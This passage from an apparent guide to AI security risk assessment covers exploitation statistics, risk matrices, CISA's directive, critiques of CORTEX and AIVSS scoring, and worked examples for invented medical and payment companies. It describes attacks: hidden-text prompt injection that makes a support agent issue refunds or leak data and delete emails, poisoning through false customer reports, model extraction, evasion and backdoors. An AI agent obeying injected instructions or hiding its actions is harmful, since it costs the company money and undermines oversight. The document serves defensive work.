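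The number of recorded flaws has more than doubled in a year, largely because people now use AI to search for them. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The share that was exploited stayed near 1.4% over the same period, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

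That percentage is easy to misread because VulnCheck divides the flaws it adds to its exploited list in a period by the CVEs published in the same period, and many of the exploited flaws are older. In 2025, for example, it added 884 flaws, equal to 1.8% of the number of CVEs published that year. According to VulnCheck (2026), only 47.7% of them had 2025 identifiers, so attackers had exploited about 420 of that year's CVEs, or just under 1%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the two counts. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws without any change in attackers' behaviour.

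The share was also "stable" only in 2026. It peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The number of exploited flaws still rose as the share fell. VulnCheck had added 1,363 by mid-November 2026, about 50% more than in all of 2025. Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

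### Which AI threats this evidence covers

EPSS and the exploited lists cover AI software that has CVE numbers, such as machine-learning libraries, model servers and agent tools. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 28 were in AI products. Garrity describes attackers using two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to break into servers, collect credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue at the time, so a company that checked only that catalogue would have missed both.

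Most of the fracture company's own threats have no CVE number. Prompt injection sometimes gets one when it affects a widely used product, as EchoLeak did, but nobody will issue one for a private assistant. Stolen passwords and bad settings have no CVE numbers either, though Help Net Security reports that, according to CISA, intruders often use them inside networks. Huwyler adds that CVE databases do not track how often models produce false or biased answers.

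| Threat | CVE data | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the library that loads the image model | Yes | Whether outsiders can reach the server |
| Hidden text in a letter | No | Tests on the assistant; reports from similar companies |
| Search account that can read every clinic's letters | No | Access logs; tests with dummy letters |
| Mislabelled training images | No | Checks on a sample of labels; expert estimates |
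| Rival copying the model through queries | No | Customers' query logs; expert estimates |
| Report that names the wrong wrist | No | Error rate in a checked sample |

### Substitutes and their biases

The maturity field in ATLAS shows whether a technique has worked in a real incident, but not how often. One incident is enough for the top rating, so the field can exaggerate the danger of a technique that somebody used once. It can also understate the danger of attacks that victims never notice. SP 800-30 adds a useful scale based on who has seen or reported the threat. A threat is "Confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "Expected" if its peers or partners have, and "Anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it. An ATLAS incident alone supports "Anticipated". If another medical software company had received letters with hidden text, the rating would be "Expected".

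Incident counts at least measure frequency, but they have the same bias towards public harms as OWASP's incident data. *CORTEX*, for example, counts 42 incidents of prompt injection and 12 of model extraction in the AI Incident Database. Model extraction may be less common, or it may be undercounted because victims never find out about it. To turn the counts into rates, the team would also need to know how many comparable systems are in use.

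Tests of the company's own system are the best evidence of whether an attempt would work, though they don't show whether anybody will make one. The tests need enough trials to narrow the estimate. The assistant obeyed the hidden text in 4 of 10 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69% (a 95% confidence interval). Testers who use only published attack texts will probably underestimate the rate, because a real attacker can adapt the letter to this assistant. The estimate may be too high if the testers know the assistant's hidden instructions.

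Expert judgement is weakest on the number of attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. Language models simulating experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, with less uncertainty. A team that asks a chatbot how many attackers to expect may therefore get a number that is too low and too precise.

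The fracture company can reduce these problems by asking each person for a range before any discussion, then checking the ranges against its logs a year later. For the hidden-text attack, it would estimate the chance of success from its tests and the chance of an attempt from its experts and similar companies.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose the company installs a filter that cuts the attack's success rate to 2% per letter. On NIST's scale that is Very Low. But, as with the unfiltered assistant, an attacker can keep sending letters. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

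1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The likelihood is 18% for 10 letters, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The same flaw is therefore rated Very Low for one letter and High for a campaign of 100. The team has to write down whether an "attempt" means one letter or the whole campaign, or two people could rate the same test results three levels apart.

Real attempts may not be independent. If the 2% is the team's estimate of the chance that the filter has a hole, sending the same letter 100 times would still have only a 2% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 87% chance. The team can find out which is closer to the truth by testing many different letters and sending some of them more than once.

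Detection makes a large difference because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose each failed letter has a 5% chance of alerting staff, who then block the attacker permanently. Each letter still has a 2% chance of success, but now also has a 4.9% chance of ending the campaign (0.98 × 0.05). The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049), or about 29%, a third of the original 87% with the same filter. Staff would have to recognise the letters whoever sent them, since an attacker whose email address is blocked could use another.

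If the experts estimate a 30% chance that anyone will run such a campaign this year, the overall likelihood is about 26% without the alerts (0.30 × 0.87) and 9% with them (0.30 × 0.29).

### Risk matrices and decision trees

The team can now combine likelihood with severity. The simplest tool is a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. In the SP 800-30 matrix, a theft with High impact and a 26% likelihood (Moderate) is a Moderate risk. With the alerts, the likelihood falls to 9% (Low) and the risk falls to Low.

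A matrix is quick and easy to explain, but its bands are crude. Likelihoods of 26% and 75% are both Moderate, so a control that cut the likelihood from 75% to 26% would not change the rating. NIST's rows for High and Very High likelihood are identical, so the choice between them never affects the result. Teams that use AIVSS for severity also risk counting likelihood twice, because its threat multiplier already includes part of it.

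To use the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) decision tree, an analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. Each path through the tree ends in an action, from waiting for the next routine update to fixing the flaw immediately.

CISA now uses similar questions to set deadlines for US federal agencies. Its June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, tells them to patch according to real-world risk instead of CVSS scores, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports. Agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

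- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If every answer indicates the greatest danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already exploited it. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into this group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Most severity scores would mark far more flaws as urgent.

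The answers depend on the data behind them. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that an organisation may struggle to verify some of them, and that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. For example, the two LangFlow flaws could meet at most three of the four conditions on an exposed server, although attackers were already exploiting them.

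The directive also doesn't address flaws without a patch, so it doesn't cover most prompt injection. The fracture company could write its own decision tree for those flaws. The tree might include the OWASP AI Exchange's three conditions for a data leak: hostile text coming in, access to sensitive data and a way to send that data out. If all three hold, the feature stays off until one of them no longer does.

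### CORTEX

*CORTEX* combines likelihood and impact with ratings of the system's circumstances. It sorts AI failures into 29 groups and uses two formulas:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

L is likelihood and I is impact, each on a scale of 0 to 5. In the published scores, the product of L and I is divided by 25 and k is 3. The other letters are ratings from 0 to 1 for the sensitivity of the setting (C), the level of regulation and oversight (G), technical exposure (T), exposure to the public (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). The weights are defaults that users can change.

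For a healthcare diagnostic assistant, the suggested ratings are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, which gives U = 1 − e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.91. The score is 0.35 × 0.91 + 0.56 ≈ 0.88, which is Critical (0.85 or above).

The 0.56 comes entirely from the five ratings of circumstances, so a threat with a likelihood of 0 would still score 0.56, or Moderate. In the published scores for a general chatbot, two groups have a likelihood of 0 and still score 0.438. All 29 groups there share the same five ratings, so multiplying likelihood by impact would rank them in the same order.

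The curve also flattens out at the top, so it dampens the most serious combinations, which *CORTEX* says it is meant to amplify. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The evidence for the scores is thin. *CORTEX* derives likelihood by ranking the groups by their number of recorded incidents, and acknowledges that the scores therefore have the database's reporting biases. Feedback loop abuse gets a likelihood of 0 despite three recorded incidents. *CORTEX* describes assigning each of more than 1,200 incidents to one group, but the counts in its table add up to 624.

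*CORTEX* also reports simulations that vary the inputs slightly around their chosen values. The median results are close to the original scores, which is almost inevitable when the inputs vary so little. This is evidence that small changes in the inputs have small effects, but not that the scores predict harm. Testing that would require recording the scores now and checking in a year whether the higher-scoring groups had caused more damage. *CORTEX* makes no such comparison, so its list of failure groups is more useful than its scores.

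### Simulating losses

Loss simulation expresses risk in money. Murray and colleagues simulate loss from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They break each attack into ATT&CK steps to estimate its chance of success. Software then draws a value for each factor from ranges given by experts, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times. They model attackers who use AI, but the same structure works for attacks on AI systems.

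Estimating the expected loss needs no software. If the theft of the letters would cost the fracture company $700,000 on average, an invented figure, the expected loss is about $182,000 a year without the alerts (0.26 × $700,000) and $61,000 with them, so the alerts are worth about $121,000 a year. The simulation also shows how much losses vary around these averages. Without the alerts, the company would lose nothing in roughly three out of four simulated years, but could lose far more than $182,000 in the others. Huwyler suggests using that spread to set financial reserves, for example at a level that losses would exceed in only 5% of simulated years.

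The output looks precise even when the inputs are guesses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a small company's estimates will be no better. The method still helps when every estimate in the range leads to the same decision. If the chance of a campaign is between 10% and 60%, the alerts are worth about $40,000 to $240,000 a year. The company should buy them at $20,000 without further study. At $150,000, it should first try to find out how many attackers there are.

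## A worked example: a fraud model and a customer support agent

An invented payment company runs two AI systems that are different enough to test most of the method. Its fraud classifier scores each card payment, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold. The company retrains the classifier every week on customers' reports that a payment was fraud or that a blocked payment was genuine. Its support agent, which runs on a supplier's language model, reads customers' emails, looks up their payments and issues refunds of up to $500 each without approval. The agent can also send a refund to a different card and edit account details.

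All figures about the company are illustrative, including the severity inputs, the number of attacks and the losses.

### The classification table

Each threat has one row, so the row for an attack with several steps lists several identifiers. They come from ATT&CK v20.1 and the 2026.07 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020). OWASP codes beginning with "ML" belong to the draft machine-learning list. This table lists owners by job title, but a real one would name them.

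| Threat | Component | Technique | OWASP entry | SP 800-53 controls | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False customer reports poison the training data | Report feed and training labels | AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | ML02, Data Poisoning Attack | SI-10(5), SR-4, SA-15(1), CM-3 | Slow poisoning through long-standing accounts | Head of fraud modelling |
| A thief copies the model file with stolen credentials | Model store | T1078.004, Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts; T1530, Data from Cloud Storage | ML05, Model Theft | IA-2, AC-6, SC-28, AU-2 | Stolen login sessions; insiders | Security lead |
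| A fraudster shapes payments to get past the classifier | Scoring service | AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data; AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | ML01, Input Manipulation Attack | SI-4(2), SA-11(2), SC-7(10) | Fraud that looks like ordinary shopping | Head of fraud operations |
| Hidden instructions in an email trigger a refund | Support agent and refund tool | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency; also LLM01:2026, ASI01 and ASI02 | AC-5, AC-6, CM-7, SI-10, AU-2 | Small refunds; careless approval | Head of customer support |

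The false reports belong under the machine-learning list rather than LLM04, the LLM list's entry for data and model poisoning, because the classifier is not a language model.

### Poisoning through customer reports

A fraud ring needs only customer accounts to poison the classifier. Its members make small purchases of one kind, such as gift cards bought late at night, and tell the company that every blocked purchase was genuine. After the next retraining, the classifier treats these purchases as safer, and the ring repeats them with stolen payment cards. AML.T0020 fits because it covers manipulated feedback as well as tampered data files.

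Suppose the company receives 20,000 honest reports a week and the ring adds 400 false ones, all about late-night gift card purchases. Only about 2% of all reports are false, so the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changes. But if 500 of the honest reports are about those purchases, the ring supplies 400 of the 900 reports on them, or 44%.

The most useful control here is therefore SA-15(1), quality metrics. Under NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI, organisations should not deploy a model that misses its quality metrics. A classifier that changes every week therefore needs a test before each weekly release. The test should use cases that investigators have confirmed and give a separate result for each kind of payment, because a single accuracy figure would not reveal errors on gift cards.

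SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company can't choose its customers, but it can accept a report only from the account that made the payment. It can also look for coordinated reports. In one incident that MITRE records, somebody flooded a virus-sharing site with altered copies of one ransomware family. McAfee's researchers noticed because the samples arrived within a short time and had the same compile time and very similar code. The equivalent here would be hundreds of "genuine" reports from accounts opened in the same week. A patient ring that uses old accounts would still get through, so the table lists slow poisoning as the residual risk.

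After an attack, provenance records (SR-4) that link each training label to the report behind it let the company remove the ring's reports. That may not be enough, because MITRE warns that the effects can persist in a trained model after the poisoned data is gone. If each week's training starts from the previous week's model, the company has to go back to a version from before the attack and retrain from there.

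### Theft and evasion are connected

The theft uses ordinary ATT&CK steps. IA-2 covers identification and authentication, including a second login step, but a thief who steals a browser's session cookie may not face that step because the victim has already completed it. SC-28 covers protecting stored data, for example by encrypting it, but encryption doesn't help if the stolen account can decrypt the file.

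A stolen classifier is also useful for evasion. With a copy on their own computer, fraudsters can try thousands of variations of a payment until one passes. The company sees none of these attempts, and a limit on payments per card would not affect them. In an exercise that MITRE records, researchers built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get emails past the real one. Weekly retraining makes a stolen copy less accurate over time, but an evasion that works on this week's model will often work on next week's.

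The two rows should therefore refer to each other. If a theft occurs, the company should raise its estimate of the evasion risk the same day. It should also check whether the stolen account could also change files, which would let the thief poison the model directly.

An attacker can evade a model without stealing it or using much mathematics. One man got through the ID.me identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on a forged licence. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and collected at least $3.4 million. A card thief can similarly evade a fraud model by splitting a $900 purchase into three and using shops that the victim already uses.

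Input validation (SI-10) is missing from the evasion row because each of these payments is valid, with a real card, a real shop and a plausible amount. The row relies on automated monitoring (SI-4(2)), threat modelling (SA-11(2)) and limits on what the system reveals (SC-7(10)). To limit what the system reveals, the company would tell a customer that a payment failed but not how close its score was to the threshold.

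NIST's guidance on SI-4(2) mentions poisoning and evasion but lists only the attack identifier for model extraction. A team that searched the draft by the identifiers for poisoning or evasion would miss this control.

### The email that asks for a refund

An attacker writes to customer support about a late parcel and hides a line of text telling the agent to refund $480 to a new card. MITRE lists email among the routes for AML.T0093. The agent reads the line as an instruction (AML.T0051.001) and uses its refund tool (AML.T0053).

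The main OWASP code is LLM03, Excessive Agency, because the company can fix the refund tool but can't make a language model immune to hidden text. The tool should take the amount and the card from the payment record, not from the email. This would apply CM-7, least functionality.

A rule that blocks refunds while the agent has an outside email in front of it is easy to get around, because hidden text in the email can tell the agent to wait until the customer's next message. OWASP also describes an attack in which an injected email makes an agent send out private information and then delete the email. The support agent therefore shouldn't be able to delete messages or edit its log.

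OWASP (2025) intended its agentic list to work with its LLM list and with AIVSS, but their category names still differ. In AIVSS, the refund attack could fall under either Agentic AI Tool Misuse or Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation, whose worked examples score 9.9 and 7.1 respectively. Copying the score from a category's example could give either number, so the company has to score its own flaw.

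### Scoring the refund threat

The example assumes a CVSS v4.0 score of 7.1 and the default threat multiplier of 0.97. Autonomy, tools and language get 1.0, because the agent acts alone, has powerful tools and takes its instructions from plain language. Self-modification gets 0, and the other six factors get 0.5 each, for a factor sum of 6.0. The AIVSS formula gives:

7.1 + (10 − 7.1) × 0.60 × 0.97 = 8.8

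Suppose the company then has an employee approve every refund and removes the agent's ability to edit accounts or refund a different card. Autonomy falls from 1.0 to 0 and tools from 1.0 to 0.5, so the factor sum is 4.5. An assessor could also declare "partial mitigation", which multiplies the whole score by 0.83, either instead of lowering the factors or in addition to it.

| What the assessor records | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS score | Band |
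|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as it is | 6.0 | 1.00 | 8.8 | High |
| Human approval and narrower tools | 4.5 | 1.00 | 8.4 | High |
| "Partial mitigation" only | 6.0 | 0.83 | 7.3 | High |
| Both | 4.5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | Medium |

The redesign lowers the score by 0.4, while the declaration lowers it by 1.5. The redesign should lower it more, because it changes what an attacker can do, whereas OWASP defines partial mitigation loosely enough to include safeguards nobody has tested against realistic attacks. An untested email filter could therefore lower the score more than having a person check every refund.

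Further redesign would not be enough, because the factors only determine where the score lies between 7.1 and 10. Even if the company cut the factor sum to 1.0, which would leave very little of the agent, the score would still be 7.4.

### When one safeguard counts twice

The score of 6.9 is fair under the rules if "partial mitigation" refers to a separate safeguard, such as a filter that removes hidden text. If it refers to the human approval that already reduced the autonomy rating, the assessor has counted one safeguard twice. The score is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which safeguard the assessor meant.

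Approval could even count a third time. CVSS has a metric for whether another person must act before the attack works, and an employee who clicks "approve" arguably qualifies. An assessor who rescored the flaw after the redesign might therefore lower the 7.1 too. OWASP's step-by-step procedure includes no check for this repeated counting.

The double count matters because it moves the threat from High to Medium, and OWASP tells users to act on differences between bands. OWASP also suggests that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release, with lighter review for lower-risk systems. Entering the same safeguard twice could therefore lead to less testing of the agent.

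To prevent this, each safeguard counts only once in the calculation, in the place shown in the table. If the company records approval only under autonomy, the score is 8.4.

Because 8.4 and 8.8 are in the same band, the redesign makes no practical difference to the rating. That seems harsh if the approval works well, so the company should report its test result beside the score, for example that approvers caught 46 of 50 planted refunds.

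Such a test should include a busy day. In MITRE's technique AML.T0046, attackers waste human reviewers' time by flooding them with minor items. Employees who see 300 harmless refunds in a morning may approve the next one without reading it. Reviewers should also see the payment record and the original email, because hidden text that can trigger a refund can probably make the agent write a convincing reason for it.

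### Comparing expected losses

AIVSS is for agents, so it can't rank the refund threat against poisoning of the classifier. Money can. The company expects 200 injection attempts a year, of which 2% succeed, at an average cost of $300:

200 × 0.02 × $300 = $1,200 a year

It estimates 0.05 serious poisoning events a year, or one every 20 years, at a cost of $2 million each:

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000 a year

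The poisoning rate is a guess, but the order doesn't depend much on it. Poisoning would have to happen less than once in about 1,700 years for its expected loss to fall below $1,200. The refund estimate could also be badly wrong without changing the order, since the emails would cost $60,000 even if all 200 succeeded.

Ranking by ATLAS maturity ratings would give a similar order, because MITRE rates training data poisoning as Realized and the three techniques in the refund row only as Demonstrated. But the ratings are a worse basis for ranking these threats. This company sees the refund attack about 200 times a year, and poisoning ranks higher here because it would cause a larger loss, which the ratings do not measure.

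The cap on refunds keeps the refund loss small. Suppose a sales manager removes it because customers of some merchants that sell machinery complain about slow refunds.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds capped at $500 | 200 × 2% × $300 | $1,200 |
| No cap, large refunds | 200 × 2% × $40,000 | $160,000 |
| No cap, more attempts, medium refunds | 1,000 × 2% × $6,000 | $120,000 |
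| Poisoning of the classifier | 0.05 × $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

With 200 attempts, the refund threat ranks above poisoning once the average successful email costs more than $25,000. That threshold could be lower, because bigger refunds would attract more attackers.

The agent already has the highest rating for tools, so its AIVSS score would probably stay at 8.8 unless the assessor also raised an impact metric in CVSS. OWASP advises teams to reassess after material changes such as new tools, models or integrations. OWASP's examples don't include a higher refund limit, so the company should add it to its own list of changes that require reassessment.

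The cap applies to each refund, but one email might trigger several. At 50 refunds per successful email, the average cost would be $15,000 and the yearly loss $60,000. The company also needs limits per customer and per day.

### What each ranking should decide

The AIVSS score is best used for decisions about the agent itself, such as which tools it may have and how much testing it needs before release. For example, a High score is a good reason to stop the agent from issuing refunds to a different card, because that change costs almost nothing. The score is a poor basis for deciding how much money to spend.

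Whether human approval is worth its cost depends on how much loss it could prevent. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 refunds a year and an employee takes one minute to check each one. At $30 an hour, checking every refund costs about $25,000 a year. While the limits hold, this would prevent a loss of at most $1,200, so the company should require approval only for unusual refunds, even though the autonomy rating would then be higher than 0. Without a cap, checking every refund would be worth the cost if it prevented more than about 16% of a $160,000 loss.

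The company should divide its security budget between threats according to expected loss. Investigators could check 100 randomly chosen customer reports a week, at ten minutes each, for about $26,000 a year. The checks are worth the cost if they cut the expected loss from poisoning by more than 26%. The company doesn't know whether they would, but it can find out by planting false reports and counting how many the investigators catch.

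The average annual loss doesn't show whether the company could survive a bad year. Poisoning would cost nothing in about 19 years out of 20 and $2 million in the other. If losing $2 million would bankrupt the company, it should buy insurance or stronger controls even if they cost slightly more than they save on average. The finance director should make that decision, because the head of fraud modelling can't commit the company's reserves.

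Theft and evasion still need estimates of their own. For evasion, the company can start from its recorded fraud losses, but it will have to work out how many of the fraudulent payments were deliberately designed to get past the model. Theft is harder to estimate because much of its cost would appear later as evasion losses. Adding a full estimate for each could count the same money twice, as the AIVSS score can count the same safeguard twice.

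### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with an hour to spend on a table like this could do the following:

- Follow one real customer report and one real email through the systems, and check that everything they reach has a row.
- Look up every technique in the stated edition and read its description as well as its title.
- Choose one control per row and ask to see its latest test.
- Recalculate one severity score from its inputs.
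- List the safeguards behind each score, and look for any that appear in more than one of the CVSS metrics, the agent factors and the mitigation factor.
- For each loss estimate, find out how wrong it would have to be to change the order.
- Ask which settings the order depends on, such as the refund cap, and who can change them.
- Ask each owner to describe the residual risk without looking at the table, and to say who accepted it.

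## Which machine-learning threats the frameworks handle well or badly

The catalogues don't cover theft, poisoning, evasion and prompt injection equally well, although the payment company's table gives each threat one row in the same format. A team can judge the coverage of each threat by asking whether the catalogues name it, whether they offer a control that works, and whether the team can test that control.

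| Threat | Named? | Control that works? | Test of the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model file | Yes | Yes, access limits | Yes |
| Vulnerable library | Yes | Yes, an update | Yes |
| Exposed interface | Yes | Yes, closing it or requiring a login | Yes |
| Weak credentials | Yes | Mostly, a second login step | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Partly, provenance records and label checks | Only for tampering that the team thinks of |
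| Tampered model from a public registry | Yes | Partly, provenance records and scans | Only for tampering that the team thinks of |
| Evasion | Yes | Weak | Only for the attacks tried |
| Extraction through permitted queries | Yes | Weak, limits that raise the cost | Yes, by copying one's own model |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Weak against the injection, good against some of the damage | Yes for the damage, less so for the injection |
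| Spread between agents | Mostly | Partly, limits on who receives outputs | Yes, in a test system |
| False outputs | By OWASP | Partly, human checks | Yes, on a sample |
| Drift | Barely | Partly, monitoring and retraining | Yes, on a sample |

### Ordinary break-ins

The method works best on threats that would exist even if the company sold conventional software. If the fracture company has applied least privilege (AC-6) to its model store, a tester can log in as a salesperson, try to download the model file and check that the download is blocked. The result will stay the same unless somebody changes the settings. If the download succeeds, the team can find the wrong setting and correct it.

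Many flaws in machine-learning software are ordinary software flaws. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, searched popular machine-learning projects for reports of security problems and found 834 valid CVE entries. The most frequent problems were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The most severe problems were in software such as the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

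A team can use a CVE entry to look for a known vulnerability in its systems. CVE-2025-32434, for example, lets a file of model weights run code on the computer that loads it, and the fracture company can quickly check whether its servers use an affected version. Getting fixes to everyone who needs them is harder. Foundjem and colleagues found clusters of vulnerable libraries and model hubs that had no effective way to track problems or pass on patches.

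They also ran a two-week trial with 16 security analysts, in which software predicted the severity of each alert and sorted the alerts into three queues. Across 412 incidents, the average time before an analyst acted fell from 37 minutes to 28, with no significant change in false alarms. The trial did not measure how many attacks succeeded. Acting nine minutes sooner can matter when an analyst has to disable a stolen account, but it helps little if nobody can tell that an attack has happened.

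### Poisoned data and models from public registries

That is the main difficulty with tampering. Suppose the fracture company builds its next image model on a free one from a public registry. It can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that the publisher released this file, but not that the publisher was honest. MITRE's ATLAS file describes attackers who build a good reputation for a model or package and then replace it with a malicious version (AML.T0109 and AML.T0111). Accepting only one exact version and hash prevents the swap, but it doesn't help if the model was malicious from the start.

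Recorded hashes also protect against two less obvious attacks. An attacker can register an account name that a trusted publisher has given up, so that old links lead to the attacker's files (AML.T0074). Large image collections are often just lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains that have expired and put different images there (AML.T0008.002).

Scanners can also miss malicious model files. Some attackers corrupt a file so that a scanner can't finish opening it, but the malicious code still runs before loading fails (AML.T0076). MITRE rates this technique as Realized. In July 2026 it added another, AML.T0018.003, in which the attacker changes the template that assembles a model's prompts. Some file formats store that template alongside the weights, so a check of the weights alone would miss the change.

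Backdoors are harder still, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Foundjem and colleagues describe a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B language model whose backdoor passed standard evaluations and then caused failures in use. More testing of the same kind is unlikely to help. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A million random test prompts, each trying one sequence, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger.

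A team can still test its usual checks by asking a colleague to plant a backdoor in a copy of the model. The checks are inadequate if they miss it, but even if they find it, they may miss other kinds of backdoor. SAFE-AI's row for model poisoning lists a single supply chain control, so it would not prompt anyone to run this test.

### Attacks that use the system as designed

A fraudster's payment, a rival's X-ray and a letter with hidden text are all inputs their systems are supposed to accept. The attacker doesn't break any rule that the software enforces, so there is no faulty line of code to patch.

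For evasion, ATLAS recommends hardening the model, for example by training it on altered inputs (AML.M0003). Models also differ in how well they resist evasion before hardening. Foundjem and colleagues collected attack success rates from earlier studies, which range from 2–13% against one type of image model classifying kidney cancers to 100% against another classifying stomach cancers. An attack on Google's commercial image service succeeded 36% of the time. The studies used different attacks and data, so the figures don't show which model is most resistant. They suggest that the choice of model may matter as much as any control, but SP 800-53 gives no guidance on which model to choose.

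Foundjem and colleagues also tested two defences against a simulated attack on a text classifier. The attacker was a former contractor who knew roughly how the classifier worked and could still use its public interface. The contractor trained a stand-in model on 200,000 sentences, then swapped synonyms in each input until the real classifier gave a wrong answer. About 600 queries were enough to do substantial damage. Limiting the query rate and hiding the classifier's confidence scores, after retraining it on hostile examples, cut the attack's success rate from 27% to 4%.

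This result is less impressive than it looks. The 27% first appears in the paper as a relative fall in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and only later as a success rate, which is a different quantity. The scenario was also synthetic, and the 4% comes from replaying the attack. An attacker who knew about the defences could slow down, use several accounts or look for different weaknesses.

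Query limits have the same problem against extraction. In another simulation by Foundjem and colleagues, a copied model reached 92% of the original's accuracy after a million queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, one account would need almost three years to send that many, but 100 accounts would need ten days. The campaigns against Anthropic's Claude models averaged about 670 queries per account, so even a lifetime limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account.

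ATLAS also advises returning less information with each answer, for example by leaving out confidence scores (AML.M0002). This should help, because the simulated copier received the model's detailed scores. But clinics pay for the answer itself, and a rival can train on that. These controls make copying slower and more expensive, which may be enough if a copy costs more than an honest competitor would spend on building its own model. The fracture company can test this by trying to copy its own model with, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries.

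A team can filter incoming text to defend against prompt injection, but ATLAS lists many places where an attacker can hide an instruction, including image metadata and encodings such as base64 (AML.T0068). ATLAS mitigation entries have no field for how well a measure works, so a team can't use them to choose between filters.

The frameworks are much better at limiting the damage after an attack gets through, using controls such as the search account's permissions and the list of addresses the assistant may email. The team should rely mainly on those limits and treat anything the filter catches as extra protection. The limits don't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as sending the right doctor a report that contains a false sentence.

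### A count of 93 threats

All the threats discussed so far appear in at least one catalogue. To look for others, Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They found 4,820 papers in a search and randomly sampled 300 of them. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the attack techniques, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages. They also report studying 854 code repositories, but the counts they give by source, 845 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database, add up to 856.

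The paper's abstract and introduction differ on which stages attackers target most. The abstract lists pretraining and inference (the use of a trained model), while the introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection. Inference is the safest conclusion because it appears in both. Even this finding partly reflects what researchers have described, because 59% of the threats come from papers and the study counts the tactics that apply to each stage. A stage with many described attacks can therefore score highly even if it is rarely attacked.

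Most of the threats that the paper reports as missing from ATLAS are new examples of techniques ATLAS already has. For the AI Incident Database, Foundjem and colleagues kept only incidents whose tactics or techniques were already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, so this part of the search could find missing cases but not missing techniques. One of the incidents, involving an app called Tek Fog that reportedly spread political propaganda in India, was a harmful use of software against people rather than an attack on an AI system.

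The abstract names three more specific gaps:

- stealing commercial language models through their interfaces
- leaks of training data that a model has memorised
- jailbreaks that an attacker refines by having the model compare candidate attacks

ATLAS has a broader entry for each (AML.T0024.002, AML.T0057 and AML.T0054), and all three predate the paper. The comparison trick is new enough to deserve its own test, but a team could file it under the existing jailbreak entry. Foundjem and colleagues also worked from an edition of ATLAS with 52 techniques, about half the number in the 2026.07 edition.

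Relying on a language model adds some doubt. On 200 CVE entries labelled by people, a simpler program scored 0.71 out of 1 for sorting them into threat types. The score rose to 0.87 when GPT-4o reconsidered the uncertain cases. However, a note in the paper indicates that the same 200 entries helped to set the threshold for "uncertain", which would exaggerate the improvement.

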